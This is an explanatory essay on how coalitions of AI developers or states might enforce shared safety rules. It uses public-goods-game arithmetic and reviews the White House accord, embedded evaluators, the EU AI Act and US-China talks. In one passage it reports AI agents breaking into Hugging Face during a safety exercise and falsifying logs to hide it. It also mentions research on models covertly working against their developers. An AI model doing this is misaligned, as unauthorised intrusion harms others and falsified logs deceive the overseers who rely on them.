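# How coalitions of AI developers or states might choose shared enforcement rules for frontier systems

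## Why would rivals in frontier AI need shared enforcement rules?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with Chinese developers close behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says the risks include loss of control over AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. A developer can lower such risks by testing a model before using it, guarding it against theft, or holding it back until safeguards are ready. These measures take time and money, and a rival that skips them gets ahead.

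Developers or states that want to escape this bind can form a coalition, a group that accepts a common set of rules. A safety rule sets out what members must do, such as testing a model before using it inside the company, or must not do. An enforcement rule sets out how the coalition detects, judges and punishes breaches of the safety rule, and who bears the cost. If rivals agree on a safety rule without an enforcement rule, each has to trust competitors who have good reasons to cheat. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviews work on AI safety and AI ethics. The papers it covers on race incentives largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They differ mainly on whether anyone can make cooperation between developers and states credible and enforceable.

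### Who pays for caution

If one developer delays a new model for three months to test it, and the testing averts a disaster, everyone benefits, including its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that avoiding an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, would protect companies' profits by preserving public trust in the whole industry. But only the developer that delays its model loses revenue and some of its lead. Countries are in a similar position, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), since each benefits when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep its own advantage.

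People inside the companies describe their situation in much the same way. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not ask for a slowdown now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

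The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* includes an obvious retort among the objections: "It is their company. They could just stop."

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Until February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company was committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates the measures it expects to take whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Some of its remaining promises to delay depend on its rivals.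 It will delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, no competitor is close, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs.

A company that explains why it has loosened a promise has an interest in justifying the change. Some precautions also burden a developer little enough that it can take them alone. Amodei, for example, committed Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else to do so. These are independent assessors with employee-like access to a developer's systems and training processes. But the structure of the argument does not depend on who makes it, and a small game illustrates it.

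### A game with four members

Economists study this kind of problem with the public goods game, an experiment in which contributing benefits the group but costs the contributor more than it returns to them. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, ran a standard version with 182 male students at a German university. Four players receive 20 units of money each. All decide at the same moment how much to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so that every unit contributed returns 0.4 units to each member, including the one who gave it. A member's earnings are therefore:

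20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four)

If each member gives either everything or nothing, these are the possible results:

| Members who contribute all 20 units | Each contributor earns | Each member who holds back earns |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| None | – | 20 |

A member that expects the other three to contribute earns 32 by contributing and 44 by holding back. If it expects nobody else to contribute, it earns 8 by contributing and 20 by holding back. Holding back earns 12 more in every case, because each of the 20 units is worth 1 if kept but returns only 0.4 to the member if contributed. So a member that cares only about its own earnings holds back regardless of what it expects the others to do, and four such members earn 20 each instead of the 32 they would earn if they all contributed. *Multi-Agent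 Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social dilemma" for situations like this, in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good.

In frontier AI, the contribution stands for whatever a developer or state gives up to make its systems safer, such as months lost to delay, computing power used for tests instead of training, or the profit from a release it cancels. The return of 0.4 stands for each member's share of the result, mainly a lower chance of a disaster that would hurt them all. A member that holds back puts its resources into the race and still benefits from the safety that the others' contributions provide.

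The numbers are illustrative, and the fit is loose in ways that matter.

Unlike the four players in the game, AI developers are not equals. The leader loses more by pausing than the company in fifth place does, and its pause probably does more for everyone's safety. The game also has no prize for coming first. A player who holds back keeps its own 20 units and deprives the others only of its contribution, whereas a developer that pulls ahead can take its rivals' customers, and a state can gain a military advantage. The temptation not to cooperate is therefore larger in reality than in the game. A lone contributor in the game still gives each of the others 8 units, but according to Anthropic, a lone pause might leave the world less safe than before.

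A disaster could also ruin the developer that cheats, which weakens the case for shared enforcement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two profit-seeking firms may restrain themselves without outside enforcement if the risk is high enough. A dilemma is therefore likely but not guaranteed.

The game has only four members, but a failure at a frontier developer could harm billions of people outside any coalition. A rule that satisfies every member may still be far too lax for the rest of the world. Members may also favor a rule for bad reasons. Critics of pacing already warn that intervention would mostly protect incumbents' profits.

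Finally, Pfattheicher and Keller told every player exactly what the other three had contributed. Nobody gives rivals in AI such exact information about each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the possibility that countries sign safety agreements and secretly continue development through classified programmes or private companies.

### Why punishment is a second dilemma

The standard remedy for free riding is punishment, which takes two main forms. In peer punishment, individual members pay to penalise another member directly. In pool punishment, members fund a common body that penalises rule-breakers for them. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compares this body to a police force funded by taxes. In AI, a developer that lost revenue by refusing to do business with a rule-breaker would be engaging in peer punishment. A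 joint inspectorate that was funded by members' dues and could impose fines would be a form of pool punishment.

Pfattheicher and Keller let their players punish one another after each round, and every unit a player spent removed 3 units from the target. In the case where one member holds back, that member has 44 units and the other three have 24 each. Holding back gained the cheat 12 units, so a fine deters only if it is larger than 12. If each of the three contributors spends 2 units at Pfattheicher and Keller's rate, together they remove 18, and the cheat drops to 26, below the 32 it would have earned by contributing. A member that expected this fine would have contributed. Punishing leaves each of the three contributors with 22 units instead of 24.

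If one of the three keeps its 2 units, the fine shrinks to 12 and the cheat ends up with exactly 32, so it has lost nothing by holding back. The member that declined to punish has 24, while the two that punished have 22 each. This is second-order free riding, which means obeying the safety rule but leaving others to pay for punishing those who break it.

If the game lasts only one round, a member that cares only about money never pays to punish a cheat, because it gets nothing back. Over many rounds, punishment can make the cheat start contributing, and every other member then earns 32 units a round instead of 24. A member would gladly spend 2 units on punishment if it were sure that its own payment would make the difference. But it can rarely be sure, especially in a larger group, and members who paid nothing gain the same 8 units a round. So punishment recreates the original problem, because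 every member wants cheats punished but would prefer that someone else pay for it.

A common fund does not remove the problem. Suppose all four members must pay 2 units into a fund before anyone knows whether there will be a breach, and the fund punishes at the same rate of three to one. If all comply, each earns 30, because the charge is due even when there is nobody to punish. A member that withholds both its contribution and its payment faces a fine of 18, financed by the other three, and ends up with 26, less than it would earn by complying. But a member that contributes its 20 units and skips only the 2-unit charge earns 32, more than anyone who pays. If one member skips the charge, only two are left to finance a fine on a cheat, and that fine is again 12.

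One solution is to also punish members who don't pay for enforcement. In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, groups that could punish only through a shared pool rarely used it until members who contributed but did not pay for punishment faced the same fine as free riders. After that, most players paid, though average earnings fell by about a third.

People are less selfish than this arithmetic assumes. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that players punish free riders heavily even when it costs them money and brings no material benefit. Over six rounds, three quarters of Pfattheicher and Keller's students at least once punished someone who had given less than they had, although no player met the same opponent twice. Pfattheicher and Keller attribute this to anger. Experiments with students cannot settle whether a board of directors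 or a foreign ministry would also accept losses to punish a rival out of anger.

### The four decisions

A developer or state considering a coalition must decide whether to join, which enforcement rule to choose with the other members, whether to comply with the safety rule, and whether to bear its share of the cost when another member does not comply.

Each member's decisions depend on what it expects the others to do. If nobody is likely to take on the burden of punishing cheaters, cheating is safe and there is little point in joining. Expectations also affect which enforcement rules members prefer. A developer that fears false accusations will want a high standard of proof, while one that expects usually to be the accuser will want a low one.

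The game with the common fund shows why these decisions need separate treatment. A member that complies in full earns 30 and one that cheats on the safety rule earns 26, so the arrangement meets the compliance condition, which requires that a member do better by obeying than by cheating. It fails the participation condition, which requires that a member do better inside the coalition than outside it. If three parties go ahead without the fourth, the outsider shares the benefit, pays no fine because it never accepted the fund's authority, and earns 44. The three members earn 22 each after their payments, slightly more than the 20 they would earn with no coalition. Raising the fine would not change this, because the outsider never pays it, and raising the members' charge would make joining less attractive.

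### Developers have governments above them

Developers are already subject to an authority that can punish them. A government can turn a safety rule into law, fine those who break it and pay the inspectors out of taxes. Because nobody may opt out of taxes, this prevents second-order free riding. Developers negotiate with each other knowing that governments have this power. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety called on all frontier developers to establish a pacing framework by mutual agreement. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, but its text leaves room for later legislation (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Governments can also hinder coordination. Amodei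 notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that people could consent to a central power that punishes those who break the law, but states, including the United States and China, have no such power above them. An international inspectorate would have only the money and access that states chose to give it, and a state that disliked its findings could withdraw both. States therefore tend to punish each other directly, with each weighing what it would lose by penalising another.

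The two levels also interfere with each other. A national law reaches only the developers within its jurisdiction, which is why the economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web, asked why China would wait if American developers paced themselves. To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules and standards of evidence. A government that is racing another also has a reason to go easy on its own companies, so it may be least willing to punish them when competition between states is most intense.

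## What enforcement have AI developers and governments agreed to so far?

By early December 2026, six American technology companies had promised the White House to submit to outside audits, two of them had let evaluators in, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of these arrangements includes a penalty for a party that breaks its commitments. The European Union's member states, by contrast, have given a central body the power to fine developers.

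| Arrangement | Who detects a breach | Who judges it | Penalty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's own staff and an auditor it hires | A committee of the company's board | None | Each company, for its own checks |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators, as far as their access goes | The evaluators, in published reports | Bad publicity | The developer, at least in staff time and access |
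| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission, subject to appeal in court | Fines and withdrawal of the model | The EU budget |
| US-China incident channel | Each government, for its own developers | Nobody | None | Each government |

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Under the accord, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish four layers of controls and audits:

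1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
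4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking follows a series of incidents. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

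The accord's "should" is weak language for a rule, but the signatories also write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it, according to passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord has no penalty for a company that fails to do it. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

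A breach would also be hard to identify. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a developer with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so passing may not mean the same thing at every company. The auditor also reports to the company's own board, so rivals may never learn of any problems it finds.

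The accord does avoid second-order free riding, but only because there is no punishment for anyone to pay for.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. From 1 January outsiders can check whether a signatory has hired an auditor by asking who it is, but the deadlines don't specify how demanding the audit has to be.

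Under a second voluntary arrangement, which Trump ordered in June, the government examines frontier models before their public release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts. Three months later its terms were still secret, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach.

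Governments can still use ordinary law against a signatory. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court will decide the case, California's taxpayers will fund the state's side, and OpenAI cannot avoid the lawsuit by withdrawing from an accord.

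### Evaluators inside the companies

Seventeen days before the signing, Amodei had proposed something more demanding, a three-step plan set out in a September essay. First, every frontier company would give embedded evaluators continuing access to verify whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. His precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Coordinated slowing has already led to a lawsuit. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

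The evaluators come first because they make the other commitments verifiable. Amodei also wants companies to start setting standards before any law passes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying he expects this to go better with permanent evaluators in place.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the rival company heads Sam Altman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) quickly backed the proposal, while Trump rejected a slowdown. Altman also promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access".

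Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, examine its models and safety practices. In November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A rival or a regulator could use this information, and the public probably would not otherwise have had it from an independent source.

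OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

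*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, sets out the unusually detailed terms of Apollo's work. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which makes it harder for OpenAI to hide that it has withheld evidence.

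Researchers interviewed in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think this falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

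Von Arx's objection is serious for enforcement because an evaluator who may examine only what a developer has agreed to show can test the developer's claims, but is less likely to discover an undisclosed breach. An employee with doubts may also keep quiet if management will hear about the conversation. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the accord, which calls only for independent assessment. Zvi thinks the programme plausibly meets that standard, but it does not meet the one Altman promised.

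### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's second essay turns from promises to law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for American legislation, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises what each would involve:

- Frontier developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
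- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A new and much more capable model could not work on its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days.
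- If a model passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, the authorities could block its training or deployment. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no values.

Under the accord, a committee of the company's own board judges whether there has been a breach and asks the company to fix it. Amodei's law would let a regulator judge breaches and stop the company. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be required by law, as it is in aviation and medicine.

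The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build the next generation of AI systems. Amodei doesn't think today's models can do this without people, but he thinks they may be able to soon. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei asks Congress to impose on everyone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay describes leading American developers as rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. Even if all the American developers waited, Chinese developers, which he says are rarely more than six to twelve months behind, would gain on them unless they waited about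 as long.

Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei calls such measures experiments, so Anthropic can still end them, much as it dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Nobody else saw the original schedule, and the company decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides which research makes models more capable and must wait, and which is safety research and need not. The blog acknowledges one outside check, which is that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its IPO prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law can punish the company for lying to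 investors about a delay, but not for ending it.

### Who writes the rules, and how strict are they?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan would let incumbents write the rules and keep others out. He argues that rules for frontier developers suit companies that can afford many lawyers. He also complains that Amodei devotes pages to making AI trustworthy but none to the officials who could shut it down.

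The charge fits some of the arrangements better than others. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so it would not burden a small firm today, though it could deter one from growing into a rival. It would also leave frontier companies liable for harm in the civil courts. A waiting period would most burden whoever had just built the most capable model, so it would be a poor way to protect a leader. The accord is more vulnerable to Le Pogam's complaint. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies will be writing the standards that are supposed to restrain them.

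Other critics think the plans are too weak. Zvi supports compulsory risk reports and independent audits of them, but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and treats another as the real one. He adds that the major developers already test their models, and that a testing requirement means little until somebody explains what happens after a bad result. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to go much further and has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

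These two complaints can both be true. Established companies that write their own rules may well write lenient ones, and even a lenient rule can be a greater burden for a newcomer than for them.

### The EU's power to fine

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, a category that includes today's frontier models. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can alert the Office to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider.

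If a provider breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A provider can challenge these decisions in the EU's Court of Justice.

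This is pool punishment funded from a common budget, so no member state can save money by not taking part in a case. Developers also cannot opt out by refusing to sign the voluntary code of practice, which the EU offered as a way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but the Act still binds Meta.

A developer can still avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe. The Act also largely excludes models that a company uses only internally, which could include a model that helps to build its successor before release. The Commission has had the power to fine these providers only since 2 August 2026, and four months is little time to investigate a breach, hear the provider's defence and impose a fine. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act sets a clear maximum penalty, but it is therefore uncertain how likely a developer is to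 have to pay it.

### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have no enforcement body above them, have so far agreed mainly to talk. After Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

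China confirmed both the dialogue and the channel but presented them more modestly. Its commerce ministry had already announced a first dialogue on AI, held as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump ruled out a slowdown. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he did not want to open up American work to a country he believed was at least a year behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

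For the channel to work, each government first has to find out about incidents at home. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Even then, a government that reported an incident would be admitting to its main rival that one of its own companies had failed, and it would face no penalty for keeping quiet. It has a reason to call when it needs the other side's help or fears that the other side will mistake an accident for an attack, but much less reason to call about a dangerous model that has not yet caused visible harm.

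Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations somewhat by saying that the US and China would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The two leaders met on 19 November, and their governments again gave different accounts. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the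 military agreement Bessent described. Neither government could therefore point to an agreed text if the other broke the agreement.

The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a departure from his earlier resistance to regulation. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

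The United States can penalize China by restricting access to the most advanced American chips. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some of them, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But the United States restricts chips to stay ahead, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so even while it negotiates with China over safety. If China expects to lose access to the chips whether or not it follows a safety rule, the restrictions give it no reason to follow one.

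## What forms of enforcement could a coalition choose, and what would each cost?

A penalty deters members from breaking a rule only if they can avoid the penalty by complying. A coalition has at least seven ways to make consequences depend on what a member does.

| Form | What someone must be able to observe | Who acts | Who loses besides the offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity alone | The breach, in terms that outsiders understand | Customers, investors, employees and voters | Other developers, if the public stops trusting the industry |
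| Peer punishment | Each member's conduct, as seen by its rivals | Any member willing to bear the cost | The punisher, and customers on both sides |
| Funded central enforcer | Each member's conduct, as seen by inspectors, and who has paid their dues | The enforcer | All members, who pay even when nobody cheats |
| Forfeited deposit | A breach clear enough to convince whoever holds the money | The holder of the deposit | Members with little cash to spare |
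| Exclusion from shared benefits | The breach, and whether the offender still gets the benefit | Whoever controls the benefit | Remaining members, who lose the offender's contribution |
| Restricted chips or cloud computing | The breach, and where the offender gets its computing power | Chipmakers, cloud companies and governments | Suppliers, and people who rely on the offender's services |
| Rewards for compliance | Compliance, for as long as the reward continues | Whoever funds the reward | The funder |

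Publicizing a violation costs the coalition little beyond the investigation, but the coalition cannot control how much the publicity harms the violator. A consumer company might lose many customers after a bad report, while a developer whose main customer is its own government might lose none. Some violations are also dangerous to describe, because thieves can learn from a report of poor security which developer's models to target.

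Under peer punishment, a developer might boycott a rule-breaker or stop warning it about cyberattacks. It would first have to see the violation or trust the rival that reported it. Companies that guard their research closely are unlikely to let every competitor inspect them, but they might admit a single inspectorate. A central enforcer can also impose fines, which transfer money from one party to another, whereas a boycott makes both sides lose business.

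Each member could deposit money with a third party in advance and lose it if it breaks the rules. The coalition then wouldn't have to extract a payment from an unwilling company or government. But the members would have to agree on who holds the money, which would be hard for the United States and China. A deposit large enough to worry the biggest developer could also keep a smaller one out.

Exclusion works only with benefits that the coalition controls. An offender would still benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, but the coalition could deny it joint research or shared computing power. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new global bodies, treats enforcing restrictions and distributing benefits as separate models. It also raises the possibility of a body that does both, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology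 and inspects nuclear sites. A careless developer becomes more dangerous if it loses access to safety research, so the coalition would do better to withhold something with commercial value and little bearing on safety.

Restricting computing power can stop a developer as well as deter it, because nobody can train a large model without chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer quickly. Withholding new chips takes longer to bite, since the offender keeps the ones it has. In either case a hospital or bank that uses the offender's models could lose its service. Some cloud companies, such as Google, also build frontier models, so they would be cutting off a competitor. (Governments can restrict chips to put pressure on non-members too, but that is a way of getting them to join.)

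Rewards avoid most of this. For example, a government could reserve its contracts for developers with a clean record. But somebody has to keep paying for good behaviour, and the sums can be large.

### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose that cheating is worth *g* to a member. This includes the costs it saves and the advantage it gains, minus whatever it spends on hiding the breach. If the member cheats, the coalition punishes it with probability *p*. Evidence is imperfect, so the coalition also punishes an honest member with probability *q*. The penalty is *F*, which can be a fine or any other loss of the same value. Membership brings benefits *b*, complying costs *c*, and staying outside is worth zero. A member's expected earnings are then:

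- if it joins and complies: b − c − qF
- if it joins and cheats: b − c + g − pF

Complying pays better when the first line is larger than the second. The benefits and compliance costs cancel out, which leaves (p − q)F > g. The compliance condition is therefore:

F > g / (p − q)

This assumes that *p* is larger than *q*. If the coalition punishes honest members as often as cheats, no penalty is large enough to deter cheating, because being honest doesn't lower a member's chance of being punished.

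The participation condition requires that the first line also be larger than zero:

b > c + qF

So membership has to be worth more than the cost of complying plus the penalties that an honest member expects to suffer by mistake.

Take a breach worth 40, a one-in-two chance of punishment for cheats and a one-in-twenty chance for honest members. The penalty must exceed 40 / 0.45, or about 89. That is more than twice the gain from cheating, mainly because half of all cheats escape. An honest member expects to lose 0.05 × 89, or about 4.4, so membership must be worth at least 4.4 more than compliance costs. The result depends heavily on the quality of the evidence:

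| Chance of punishing a cheat | Chance of punishing an honest member | Smallest penalty that deters | Honest member's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 89 | 4.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 53 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 200 | 10.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 84 | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 67 | 13.3 |

Better detection helps with both conditions. If the chance of catching a breach rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the coalition can cut the penalty by 40 per cent without weakening deterrence, and honest members lose less to false accusations. A larger penalty improves only deterrence. Doubling it from 89 to 178 deters breaches worth up to 80, but it also doubles an honest member's expected loss, to 8.9, and a cautious developer might then prefer to stay out.

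The last row of the table shows that lowering the standard of proof is a poor way to reduce the penalty. The coalition catches more cheats, so the minimum penalty falls to 67, but it also accuses more honest members, whose expected loss triples. It helps more to gather evidence that distinguishes cheats from honest members, for example through access to training records. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and used on-site inspections to check each other's work. Counting missiles is much easier than telling whether a developer used a model internally before it had finished testing the model.

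Under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, a developer with a turnover of €50 billion risks a fine of at most €1.5 billion. By the same arithmetic, with chances of 0.5 and 0.05, a fine of that size deters only breaches worth less than €675 million. Withdrawal from the European market could cost such a developer far more.

Deposits, rewards and exclusion all fit the formula, with some differences. A deposit of 89 deters as well as a fine of 89, but it ties up the member's money. If the deposit earns nothing and the member could have earned 5 per cent elsewhere, the member loses about 4.4 a year.

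A reward for a clean record must also exceed 89, because an honest member receives it 95 per cent of the time and a cheat 50 per cent of the time, the same difference as with a fine. The participation condition becomes much easier to meet, because an honest member now expects to gain 84 instead of losing 4.4. But when all four members are honest, the funder pays out about 338 per period. If the members raise that money themselves, the scheme is effectively a deposit.

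Exclusion can't take away more than the coalition's benefits are worth. A coalition that threatens to exclude a cheating member for one period therefore needs benefits worth at least 89 per period. If they are worth less, the exclusion must last longer.

The effect of fines also depends on who receives the money. Suppose the coalition divides every fine equally among the other members. Each of four honest members then expects to pay 4.4 and to receive a third of the 13.3 that the other three expect to pay, which is also 4.4. False accusations then cost honest members nothing on average. But each member profits whenever the coalition convicts someone else, which gives members a reason to make false accusations. Giving the money to an outside cause removes this incentive but restores the expected loss.

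If a developer believes that cheating will give it a decisive lead over everyone else, the expected gain may exceed everything it owns, and then no fine can deter it. In that case, the coalition has to detect the breach early enough to stop it, for instance by cutting off the developer's computing power.

*p* is the chance of punishment, which can be much lower than the chance of detection because someone has to be willing to punish. Experiments give some idea of how often people punish and what it costs them.

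### The punisher's fee

Fehr and Gächter ran their experiment with 112 students in Zurich. Groups of four played ten rounds of the same basic game as Pfattheicher and Keller's students. After each round, players could assign punishment points to one another, and each point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30.

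A player acting alone had to pay 30 tokens to wipe out a free rider's earnings, while three players acting together could do it for a total of 14. This made joint punishment attractive, but the players could not talk to each other to arrange it.

Many players paid to punish others anyway. In groups that stayed together for all ten rounds, average contributions were 17.0 tokens out of 20 with punishment and 7.5 without. The gap was widest in the final round, when 82.5 per cent of players contributed everything they had with punishment, and 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing without it. Even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so that a punisher could hardly expect to benefit later, contributions averaged 11.5 tokens with punishment and 3.7 without.

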